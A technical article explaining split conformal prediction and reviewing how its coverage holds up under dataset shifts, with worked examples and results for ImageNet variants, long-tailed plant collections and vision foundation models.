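# How well conformal prediction keeps its coverage on real dataset shifts

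## How conformal prediction works and how its coverage is measured

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for adding a margin of error to a predictive model's output. It produces a *prediction set* instead of a single answer. The set is a list of labels for a classifier, or an interval for a model that predicts a number. It contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand, usually 90%. For example, an image classifier might return "fox squirrel" alone for a clear photograph and "fox squirrel, marmot, weasel" for a blurred one, and the sets would include the true animal for about 90% of photographs.

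Statisticians call the promised rate the *nominal coverage* and write it as 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. The *empirical coverage* is the share of test cases whose prediction sets contain the true outcome. The *coverage gap* is the nominal coverage minus the empirical coverage, so it is positive when the sets miss the true outcome more often than promised.

Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders proved the basic guarantee, and a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, set out the theory. Much of the method's appeal is that it assumes little. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that it works with any trained model, good or bad, any data distribution and a finite amount of data. However, the examples used to set it up and the cases it is then applied to must be exchangeable,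 which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. This condition often fails in practice, for example when hospitals buy new scanners, customers change their habits, or people upload photographs that differ from the ones researchers collected.

### The procedure

*Split* conformal prediction is the most widely used version. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

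1. Train a model, or take one off the shelf, and leave it unchanged from here on.
2. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the candidate label y fits the input x according to the model. Higher means a worse fit.
3. Take n labelled examples that the model did not see in training, the *calibration set*, and compute the score of each example's true label.
4. Sort these n scores and pick the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q̂, the *threshold*.
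5. For a new input, score every candidate label and admit to the prediction set each one that scores q̂ or lower.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the fourth step gives 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores. At the same α, with fewer than nine calibration examples, the required score does not exist (with eight, for instance, it would be the ninth smallest). The threshold is then infinite and every set contains every label, which is valid but useless.

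The coverage guarantee follows from ranking the new case's true-label score among the n calibration scores. If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them has the same joint probability, then the new score is equally likely to hold each of the n + 1 ranks, leaving ties aside. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n + 1). For the 901st of 1,000 calibration scores, that is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The 900th would give 89.91%, just below the 90% target, which is why the formula uses n + 1 and rounds up. In general, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when the scores have no ties.

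Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Independence itself is not necessary.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A worse model produces larger sets, but they still reach 90% coverage. Even a score made of random noise would reach 90%, because the threshold would rise until the sets held a large enough random sample of the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible label with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. It has exactly 90% coverage and would keep it under any change in the data. Coverage that holds after a change of domain is therefore useful only if the sets are still small enough to use, so coverage should be reported with the average set size.

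The guarantee requires the calibration set and the test cases to come from the same population, but the training data can come from a different one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation, in which an old model trained on one population regains its guarantee on another when it is given a fresh calibration set from that population. The drawback is the cost of labelling the new data. The guarantee also fails if a developer compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. The true labels of the calibration examples have then influenced the choice but the test case's label has not, so the calibration examples and the test case are no longer symmetric.

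The guarantee is also *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over all test cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example with two groups, A with 90% of the population and B with 10%. Sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage. Zhou and colleagues give an example closer to machine learning practice, in which a model has memorised 90% of the population and fails on the rest. Average coverage is on target, but the sets fail for the remaining 10%, the people for whom they would be useful.

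### The three common scores

Most of the classification studies use one of three scores, each of which starts from the probabilities that a classifier outputs for its labels.

The *threshold score*, also called THR or LAC, is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. The prediction set then contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. *Adaptive prediction sets* (APS) score a label by adding its probability to those of all labels ranked above it. *Regularised adaptive prediction sets* (RAPS) use the same sum and add a penalty λ for each rank beyond a cut-off. The example below gives a classifier's probabilities for five labels on one input and the resulting scores, with a RAPS penalty of 0.1 for each rank after the second.

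| Label | Probability | Threshold score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Each score gets its own threshold from the calibration set, so the numbers can't be compared across columns. The scores differ in which labels end up near the threshold. The threshold score tends to produce the smallest sets on average but covers hard cases less well. APS adapts better to difficulty, because when the probabilities are spread evenly, many labels enter the set before the running total reaches the threshold. With hundreds of classes, APS sets can become too large, because the tail contains many labels with tiny probabilities and running totals just under 1. The RAPS penalty pushes those labels over the threshold,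 which keeps them out of the set.

The sizes can differ a lot. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated and tested a vision transformer on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs, with no shift involved. All three scores covered 90% of the test images to within a fifth of a point. The average set held 1.56 labels with the threshold score, 12.37 with APS and 1.67 with RAPS. For a ResNet-152, an older convolutional network, the figures were 1.46, 3.67 and 2.15. (Their paper writes the threshold score as the probability itself and keeps the labels *above* a cut-off, which gives the same sets.)

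For models that predict a number, the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂, which has the same width for every input. A common refinement, conformalised quantile regression, starts from a model that estimates a low and a high quantile of the answer, so the width can vary with the input. It then moves both ends outward or inward by q̂.

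### What a frozen threshold does on new data

The *source* is the domain that supplies the calibration data, and the *target* is the domain where the method then runs. In a *frozen-threshold test*, the experimenter computes the threshold q̂ on labelled source data and, without changing it, measures coverage on labelled target data. Kasa and Taylor did this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set the threshold on half of its validation images, then used it to produce prediction sets for the other half and for several altered or newly gathered collections.

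By the fifth step of the procedure, a label is in the set if and only if its score is at most q̂. That applies to the true label as to any other. So a test case counts as a hit exactly when its true-label score is at most q̂, and

coverage on the target = share of target cases whose true-label score is ≤ q̂.

Coverage on the target is F(q̂), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the true-label scores on the target. This holds exactly under any type of shift. Angelopoulos and Bates use it to shorten their code, which computes coverage without building the sets. The scores of the wrong labels determine how large the sets are but don't affect coverage.

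A shift changes coverage only if it moves a net share of true-label scores across q̂, so even a drastic change to the inputs can leave coverage intact. If many scores sit just below q̂, a shift too small to see can open a coverage gap. Accuracy depends instead on whether the true label ranks above all the others.

A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a classifier uses the threshold score and the source data gave q̂ = 0.8, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The table groups 100 cases from the source and 100 from each of four targets by the true label's score. In the first column, the true label has a probability above one half, so it ranks first. In the next two columns, another label ranks first.

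| Data | Score below 0.5 | Score 0.5 to 0.8 | Score above 0.8 | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Target A | 65 | 10 | 25 | 65% | 75% |
| Target B | 65 | 25 | 10 | 65% | 90% |
| Target C | 65 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 97% |
| Target D | 80 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 82% |

The classifier's accuracy is 15 points lower on targets A, B and C than on the source. In A, the new errors are confident ones that leave the true label with almost no probability, so coverage also drops by 15 points. In B, the new errors are near misses. The true label ranks second with a probability of about 0.3, which is still high enough to include it in the prediction set, so the coverage gap is zero. In C, the new errors are also near misses, and some of the old confident errors have become near misses too, so coverage rises. Target D has the same accuracy as the source but a coverage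 gap of eight points, because some true labels that used to rank second with a fair probability now get almost none.

Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested a ResNet-50 with a nominal coverage of 99% on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell from 76.9% on ImageNet to 64.7% on ImageNetV2, while coverage fell from 99% to 97%. The average prediction set grew from 32 labels to 51, because the classifier spread its probability more thinly over the new photographs and more labels passed the fixed threshold. The two-point drop in coverage tripled the rate at which sets missed the true label, from the 1% the user had accepted to 3%.

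Coverage does not have to fall steadily as a shift grows. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, rotated images of handwritten digits in steps of 15 degrees. Coverage was still at least 95% for all seven of their models at 15 degrees, then fell, and rose again after about 120 degrees, probably because digits such as 0 and 8 look the same upside down. Kompa and colleagues built each prediction set by collecting the most probable labels until their probabilities added up to 95%. This amounts to APS with an uncalibrated threshold, so the sets were not conformal. But the rule stayed fixed while the images changed, as in a frozen-threshold test, so the identity above still applies.

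Theory limits how far coverage can fall under a shift. Coverage on either domain is the probability that the score is at most q̂, so the two coverages can differ by at most the total variation distance between the score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that also holds for dependent data. It depends on how much the joint distribution of the data changes when the test case swaps places with a calibration case. Such bounds limit the loss of coverage but don't predict its size. For photographs from a visibly different collection, the distance between the raw data distributions will be close to its maximum of 1, and a bound based on that distance allows almost any coverage, including the two-point loss on ImageNetV2.

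### Kinds of shift

The literature sorts shifts by which part of the data distribution moves and which part stays.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a hospital might calibrate a diagnostic model mostly on young adults and then use it on a geriatric ward, where the same scan still implies the same probability of each diagnosis. Angelopoulos and colleagues use two groups to explain why the threshold becomes wrong. If one group has low scores and the source contains too many of its members, the threshold is too low for the target. If the source contains too few, the threshold is too high and the sets are larger than necessary.

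Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, the share of patients with influenza might rise from 5% to 30% during an influenza season, while the symptoms stay the same. Coverage on the target is then the average of the coverages for each class, weighted by the new mix, so a class with low coverage lowers the average more once it becomes common.

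The dependence of labels on inputs can also change, which many papers call concept shift or concept drift. Zhou and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where fraudsters keep changing their tactics to get past the detector. A pattern of payments that was legitimate last year may be fraud this year. Source labels are then wrong for the target, and if the payments themselves look the same as before, no amount of unlabelled target data will reveal the change.

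In a *subpopulation shift*, the proportions of the groups change, or a group appears that was not in the source data. In the example of groups A and B, the sets always cover A and always fail for B. If B grows from 10% to 30% of the population, coverage falls from 90% to 70%, and if B disappears, coverage rises to 100%. The model, the threshold and the characteristics of each person stay the same in both cases.

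These categories overlap. A subpopulation shift is also a covariate shift if the input reveals who belongs to which group and labels depend on inputs as before. If the input hides the group, the same change in proportions can look like a change in how labels depend on inputs. A move to another hospital usually changes the patients, machines and annotators together, so one can't tell from the coverage figure alone which change caused a gap. The categories matter mostly for restoring coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting the calibration examples restores the guarantee under any shift for which the ratio of target to source probabilities is known and finite, but they regard covariate shift and label shift as the main cases in which one can hope to estimate that ratio.

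Prediction sets with 90% coverage at every input value would keep it under every covariate shift, and sets with 90% coverage for every class would keep it under every label shift. Coverage for every class is attainable with enough examples of each class, but coverage at every input value is not. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when inputs vary continuously and answers are real numbers, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input value for all distributions must return sets of infinite length at least 90% of the time.

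### Telling a gap from noise

Even with no shift, a single run of split conformal prediction with a 90% target will usually not cover exactly 90% of test cases. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and test cases, and any one calibration set usually gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vladimir Vovk, 2012) derives the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, assuming that the data are independent draws from one distribution and that no scores tie. Replacing each calibration score with the share of the population that scores no higher gives independent values that are uniform between 0 and 1. The value that replaces the threshold is the coverage the threshold would have on an unlimited test set. Coverage therefore has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform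 random numbers, which is Beta(k, n+1−k) with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result, because without independence the distribution of calibration scores need not approach the population distribution, however many scores there are.

At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 4.1 points with 50 calibration examples, 3.0 with 100, 1.3 with 500 and 0.9 with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. To reach at least 90% coverage for, say, 95 out of 100 calibration sets, one can use the same Beta distribution to choose a slightly stricter level.

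The test set adds noise of its own. Counting hits among m independent cases has a binomial standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/m), which is 0.3 points for 10,000 cases and nearly 4 points for 60. Angelopoulos and Bates combine both sources. With l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋, the variance of the empirical coverage in one run is

l(n+1−l)(n+m+1) / [m(n+1)²(n+2)].

For α = 0.1 this gives the following standard deviations, in percentage points.

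| Calibration examples | Threshold is the | Unlimited test set | 10,000 test cases | 60 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46th smallest score | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 451st | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Whether an empirical coverage of 84% is evidence of a shift therefore depends on the sample sizes. With 50 calibration examples and 60 test cases, 84% is about one standard deviation below the 90% target, and exchangeable data would often do as badly. With 1,000 calibration examples and 10,000 test cases, it is six standard deviations below, so the data are not exchangeable. The two-point gap on ImageNetV2 is also too large to be chance, because about 25,000 calibration images make the threshold very stable and the 10,000 test images give a standard error of about 0.17 points at 97% coverage.

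The table shows the noise to expect without shift, so it is the right reference for deciding whether a coverage gap exists. It is less suited to estimating the uncertainty of the gap itself, because the effect of a threshold error on target coverage is proportional to the density of the target's true-label scores around q̂. If that density is twice the source's, the same error changes target coverage by twice as much as source coverage.

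Many studies repeat the experiment over random splits of the source data and report the mean. Kasa and Taylor averaged ten such trials. Averaging reduces the error from the random choice of calibration data, as far as the pool of source data allows. But every trial measures coverage on the same target cases, so even a hundred trials do not reduce the sampling error from having only 60 target cases. The binomial formula also assumes that cases are independent. When test data come in clusters, such as ten scans from one patient, the true error is larger than the formula gives.

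## ImageNet models on corrupted, re-collected and redrawn images

More frozen-threshold tests use ImageNet than any other image collection. Several research groups have built other test sets with the same class names, so experimenters can compute a threshold on ordinary ImageNet photographs and apply it unchanged to drawings, blurred images or photographs collected separately. Most of the networks in these tests date from 2023 or earlier.

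### How the test sets came about

| Collection | Images | Classes | How its makers produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Drawings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of the objects |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Unaltered photographs that people recognise and a ResNet-50 misclassifies |
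| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches, about 50 for each class |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 for each corruption and severity | 1,000 | ImageNet's validation photographs with noise, blur, or changed brightness or contrast, at five severities |
| ImageNet-W | 50,000 | 1,000 | ImageNet's validation photographs under a translucent watermark |

The first four are natural shifts, and papers on robustness use them as a standard set. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), both about adapting vision-language models to new images, describe them as the table does. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-W are synthetic shifts that alter the pixels of the original photographs and keep their labels.

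The makers of ImageNet-V2 tried to avoid any shift, and Kasa and Taylor note that it is hard to establish whether they succeeded. A classifier could do worse on the new photographs because they differ from the old ones, or because researchers spent a decade tuning their networks on the old validation images. In both cases the classifier's scores on the old and new images are not exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. A coverage gap on ImageNet-V2 therefore shows the effect of calibrating on a heavily used benchmark and then predicting on new data, but not which of the two causes is responsible.

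ImageNet-A has the opposite problem because its images were chosen to be hard for a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 therefore gets almost none of them right, and networks that resemble it are at a disadvantage too.

### Six networks with one frozen threshold

Kasa and Taylor tested two ResNets and four transformers. Two of the transformers were DeiTs, trained only on ImageNet, and two were ViTs, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The target coverage was 90%, and on the half of ImageNet's validation images that they had not used for calibration, coverage was between 89.8% and 90.0% for every network and score. The table gives accuracy, and coverage with the threshold score, in per cent.

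| Network | ImageNet accuracy | V2 accuracy | V2 coverage | R accuracy | R coverage | A accuracy | A coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.2 | 80.9 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 67.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 | 17.6 |
| DeiT-S | 81.3 | 70.7 | 81.1 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 26.0 | 39.6 |
| DeiT-B | 83.8 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 46.9 |
| ViT-S | 81.3 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 26.8 | 37.5 |
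| ViT-B | 84.6 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 43.1 | 48.6 |

On ImageNet-V2, coverage is about nine points below the target for all six networks, so the prediction sets miss the true label almost twice as often as they should. The sampling error with 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points, too small to explain the gap. The sets miss the true label for 42% to 50% of images in ImageNet-R and for more than half in ImageNet-A.

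ResNet-50's coverage on ImageNet-A is only 3%, which is too low to be explained by misclassification alone. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network is right 76.1% of the time and its prediction sets contain the true label 89.9% of the time. Even if the sets contain the true label for every image it classifies correctly, the other 13.8 points of coverage must come from the 23.9% of images it misclassifies. The sets therefore contain the true label for at least 58% of its ordinary mistakes, compared with 3% of its mistakes on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A evidently contains few near misses and many images for which the network gives the true label almost no probability. Its images came from a deliberate search for bad cases, so the 3% is not a forecast of coverage on photographs collected without such a search.

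Kasa and Taylor conclude that prediction sets grow under shift, and they treat the growth as a sign of the network's uncertainty. Their figures support this for the ResNets: with the threshold score, the average ResNet-50 set grew from 2.05 labels on ImageNet to 3.37 on ImageNet-R. But the sets of all four transformers shrank on ImageNet-R, and ViT-B's average fell from 1.19 labels to 0.95. An average of 0.95 means that at least 5% of the images got an empty set, which can happen when a network spreads its probability over so many labels that none clears the threshold score's cut-off. A user who watches only the average set size would therefore get no warning that ViT-B's coverage had fallen from 90% to 58%.

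### How much the choice of score helps

APS is the most robust of the three scores on these data. The table gives coverage in per cent and, after the slash, the average number of labels in a set.

| Network and test set | Threshold score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.9 / 2.05 | 89.9 / 9.06 | 89.9 / 3.78 |
| ResNet-50, V2 | 80.9 / 2.46 | 86.3 / 15.80 | 76.6 / 2.25 |
| ResNet-50, R | 50.4 / 3.37 | 71.0 / 26.55 | 48.9 / 3.49 |
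| ResNet-50, A | 2.9 / 3.08 | 20.3 / 16.13 | 2.0 / 3.08 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 90.0 / 1.19 | 90.0 / 4.64 | 89.9 / 1.54 |
| ViT-B, V2 | 80.5 / 1.22 | 87.7 / 9.10 | 84.3 / 1.89 |
| ViT-B, R | 58.1 / 0.95 | 83.6 / 27.47 | 67.9 / 3.20 |
| ViT-B, A | 48.6 / 1.20 | 80.3 / 16.39 | 63.6 / 3.13 |

APS gets its robustness from sets that grow as a network's probabilities flatten, which makes them more likely to include the true label. The average ViT-B set on ImageNet-R holds 27 labels, which is a lot for a user to act on. DeiT-S is the extreme case, with APS sets that already contain 91 labels on ordinary ImageNet images and 133 on V2, or 13% of all classes. It has the highest APS coverage of the six networks on all three natural collections (90.1% on V2, 85.1% on R, 82.8% on A), although it is far from the most accurate.

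Even so, APS reaches the 90% coverage target in only one of the eighteen combinations of network and natural test set, DeiT-S on V2. RAPS, which adds a penalty to keep the prediction sets small, loses most of APS's gain in coverage. On these three test sets, RAPS has higher coverage than the threshold score for the transformers and slightly lower coverage for the ResNets.

The RAPS figures for the ResNets are somewhat doubtful. For Gaussian noise, the five coverages that Kasa and Taylor list for ResNet-50, one per severity, average 64.0%, but their summary gives 48.7%. For ResNet-152 the two figures are 70.6% and 57.6%. The transformers' figures agree to within a percentage point. The RAPS settings also differ between the two kinds of network (a penalty of 0.01 after the fifth rank for the ResNets, 0.1 after the second for the transformers), so differences in their RAPS results can't be attributed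 to architecture alone.

### Graded corruptions compared with real shifts

ImageNet-C offers something that natural collections can't, a dial. Kasa and Taylor used four of its corruptions, one from each main category, and turned each from severity 1 to 5. The table gives the coverage of the threshold score, again with a 90% target. (Their own table labels the noise results as blur, but the averages match those they report for Gaussian noise.)

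| Network and corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, brightness | 87.1 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50, contrast | 80.8 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 77.9 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 31.4 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50, motion blur | 80.9 | 71.4 | 53.3 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| ViT-B, brightness | 87.7 | 87.2 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| ViT-B, contrast | 85.3 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 63.7 | 28.0 |
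| ViT-B, Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 82.1 | 77.1 | 68.3 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B, motion blur | 85.2 | 81.9 | 74.7 | 63.2 | 54.2 |

Every column of the table uses the same photographs, labels and mix of classes, so the corruption alone causes the loss of coverage. Coverage is below target even at the mildest setting and falls with every step in severity, but the decline is far from linear. ViT-B loses under four points between contrast severities 1 and 2 and more than 35 between 4 and 5. A mild corruption pushes only the true-label scores that were already close to the threshold past it, while a corruption strong enough to move the bulk of the scores makes coverage drop sharply. A larger shift does not always do more harm, though, as the rotated digits in Kompa and colleagues' test of non-conformal methods showed.

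Corruption severity levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of real-world shift, so the table can't show which severity matches a new camera or a new country. ResNet-50's coverage on ImageNet-V2, 80.9%, equals its coverage at severity 1 for contrast and motion blur and at severity 4 for brightness, while even the mildest noise lowers coverage more. ViT-B's coverage on V2, 80.5%, matches contrast at severity 3 and falls between severities 2 and 3 for noise and blur, and no brightness severity lowers its coverage as much. The same new photographs therefore correspond to severity 1, 3, 4 or "more than 5", depending on the corruption and the network.

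The networks also rank differently on corrupted images than on re-collected or redrawn ones. At contrast severity 5, DeiT-S covers 63.3% of cases, compared with 28.0% for ViT-B and 6.6% for ResNet-152. On V2 the three are level, and on ImageNet-R DeiT-S has the lowest coverage.

The two kinds of shift differ most clearly with APS. ResNet-50 classifies 36.2% of motion-blurred images correctly, averaged over the five severities, and also 36.2% of ImageNet-R. Coverage with the threshold score is similar too, at 52.8% on the blurred images and 50.4% on ImageNet-R. With APS, coverage is 86.4% on the blurred images and 71.0% on ImageNet-R. The average APS set holds 118 labels for a blurred image and 27 for a rendition. ImageNet-R uses only 200 of the classes, so the set sizes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that blur spreads out the network's probabilities, while a cartoon tends to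 make it assign high probability to a wrong class. APS enlarges its sets only when the probabilities are spread out, so it protects coverage much less on renditions than under blur.

In each of the 24 combinations of network and ImageNet-C corruption, average APS coverage is at least 81.5%, and in 11 of them it is 90% or more. For DeiT-B under reduced contrast, coverage is 98.4%, and the prediction sets contain 216 labels on average. On ImageNet-R, APS coverage is 5 to 19 points below its target, a shortfall that tests on ImageNet-C alone would not lead one to expect.

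The effect of a synthetic shift can depend heavily on the type of network. With the threshold score, a translucent watermark over the photograph cuts the coverage of the two ResNets to 65.7% and 63.7%, while the four transformers lose only four to six points. With APS, the transformers stay between 90.4% and 91.2%. Earlier work found that vision models use watermarks as a shortcut to the label, which would explain why such a small change harms some of them so much.

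### Accuracy as a guide to coverage

Measuring coverage directly requires labelled data from the target, but developers often know roughly how much accuracy their model loses on new data. In Kasa and Taylor's results for the threshold score, the loss of coverage on V2, R and A is within five points of the loss of accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and collection. On V2, ViT-B loses 10.6 points of accuracy and 9.5 of coverage, and on R it loses 27.8 of accuracy and 31.9 of coverage. The exception is ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where coverage falls by 87 points and accuracy by 76.

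This rule of thumb holds because the target is close to the accuracy. A network that is right 76% to 85% of the time needs sets of only one or two labels to reach a 90% target. Coverage is then mostly accuracy, plus a small share of images whose true label is in the set but not ranked first, so the two fall together. A 99% target requires far larger sets, and the rule breaks down. In the ResNet-50 example of the previous section, accuracy fell by twelve points on V2 and coverage by two.

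Kasa and Taylor find that coverage under shift generally rises with the network's accuracy, most visibly for RAPS and at high corruption levels, and less for the threshold score. They take this as a reason to invest in better base models. The trend is strong on ImageNet-A, but the least accurate network there is the ResNet-50 that was used to select the images. On V2, the threshold score shows no such trend. The six networks' coverages lie between 80.5% and 81.5%, and ViT-B, the most accurate network, has the lowest.

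A simple explanation is that calibration brings every network to 90% coverage on ImageNet. The better network therefore gets a stricter threshold and smaller sets (1.19 labels for ViT-B against 2.05 for ResNet-50), with no spare coverage to absorb a shift. To get more safety from the better model, a user would have to set a higher coverage target and accept larger sets.

### Training for smaller sets

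Conformal prediction is normally applied after training, but *conformal training* makes it part of the training loop. It splits each training batch in two, using one half to set a threshold and the other to form prediction sets. It computes the threshold with a smooth version of sorting so that gradients can pass through it. The loss combines the average size of the sets with a penalty for sets that omit the true label. The trained model still needs the usual calibration, because the smooth approximations don't guarantee coverage.

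Kasa and Taylor re-initialised the last layer of a pre-trained ResNet-50 and trained it once with the ordinary loss and once with the conformal loss. The version trained with the ordinary loss is the ResNet-50 with 99% nominal coverage from the previous section.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet coverage / set size | V2 accuracy | V2 coverage / set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 99 / 32.2 | 64.7 | 97 / 50.8 |
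| Conformal | 72.4 | 99 / 29.9 | 60.5 | 97 / 47.0 |

Conformal training made the sets about 7% smaller on both collections and lowered accuracy by four points. It left coverage on ImageNet-V2 unchanged to the nearest point, which is not surprising, since the training data contained no shifted images and nothing in the loss rewards coverage on them. The test covered only one network and one mild shift, and the target was so high that differences of less than a point, which the rounded figures hide, could matter.

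### Plants and animals with many rare species

Kasa and Taylor also tested collections with very uneven classes. In PlantNet-300k, 80% of the roughly thousand species account for only 11% of the photographs. Calibration and test data have the same skewed mix, and marginal coverage is on target. But with the threshold score, coverage averaged over species, with each species weighted equally, is only 50.5% for ResNet-152, 54.1% for DeiT-B and 46.1% for ViT-B. With APS it is between 65% and 74%.

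These averages are the coverage to expect after a label shift to an even mix of species. A project that photographed every species equally often, with everything else unchanged, could expect ViT-B's 90% sets to contain the right species less than half the time.

Kasa and Taylor also report that coverage falls below 90% for up to 74% of species. This figure exaggerates the problem, since some species have a single test photograph and one miss puts their coverage at 0%. The two iNaturalist collections show how large this effect can be. Their validation sets hold three photographs per class, and Kasa and Taylor put half of all photographs in the test part. If coverage were exactly 90% for every class, each photograph would have a 5% chance of landing in the test part and being missed, so 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the classes would fall below 90% by chance. The reported figures are 11% to 15%, so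 they are no evidence that coverage differs between classes. The average over species is more trustworthy, because random errors in a thousand classes largely cancel.

The standard remedy is a separate threshold for each class. On PlantNet it raised the average species coverage of ViT-B with the threshold score from 46% to 66%, while the average set grew from 1.6 labels to 10.6. With APS the average species coverage was 95% to 98%, but the sets held between 332 and 690 labels. Kasa and Taylor attribute the remaining failures partly to the high variance of thresholds calculated from a handful of photographs. Variance can explain why individual species miss the target, but not an average of 66% over a thousand species, since thresholds that are too high would balance those that are too low. A more likely cause seems to be the use of finite thresholds for species with fewer than nine calibration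 photographs. These species need an infinite threshold at this target, so a finite one would lower their coverage.

### Foundation models

The newer networks in this literature are *foundation models*, which learn general image features from very large collections, often without class labels. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared 17 of them in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024). They include CLIP, which learns to match images to captions; DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images alone; and VICReg, a family of convolutional networks that also learns without labels. None of these outputs ImageNet classes by itself, so Fillioux and colleagues froze each network and trained a *linear probe* on its features, a single layer that turns them into class probabilities.

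Without any shift, all the models reach 90% coverage on ImageNet, as expected, and the more accurate ones do it with smaller sets. The size of APS sets also depends on the training method. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels has 76.1% accuracy and averages 38.8 labels per APS set, while a CLIP model with 72.0% accuracy averages 9.5. Temperature scaling, a standard method for making the probabilities less confident, leaves DINOv2-B's threshold-score sets at 1.36 labels but increases its APS sets from 7.5 to 10.5. The size of an APS set, and with it the margin APS has for keeping its coverage under shift, depends heavily on how much probability the network assigns to unlikely labels.

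In their shift experiment, Fillioux and colleagues calibrated three models on ImageNet and tested them on the four natural collections. The table gives coverage in per cent, first for the threshold score and then for APS, with a 90% target.

| Test set | DINOv2-B | VICReg | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.9 / 89.2 | 86.7 / 87.1 | 87.7 / 86.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 88.4 / 90.4 | 82.6 / 87.9 | 87.7 / 90.0 |
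| ImageNet-R | 86.7 / 91.0 | 76.1 / 89.7 | 89.3 / 93.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 64.6 / 89.7 | 53.1 / 87.9 | 64.8 / 91.2 |

These models appear to be a large improvement on the networks in the 2023 study. The coverage gap on V2 shrinks from nine points to two or three, and CLIP covers renditions almost as well as photographs. APS stays within four points of the target everywhere, but its sets on ImageNet-A hold 25 labels for DINOv2-B, 39 for CLIP and 60 for VICReg. Every combination of model and score leaves at least one ImageNet-A class entirely uncovered. Fillioux and colleagues conclude that transformers withstand shift better than convolutional networks. However, the comparison includes only one convolutional model, and its training also differs from that of the other two, so the results can't show whether architecture or training explains the difference. Accuracy on ImageNet is again a weak guide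 to coverage under shift, since VICReg is more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but has worse coverage on every shifted collection with the threshold score.

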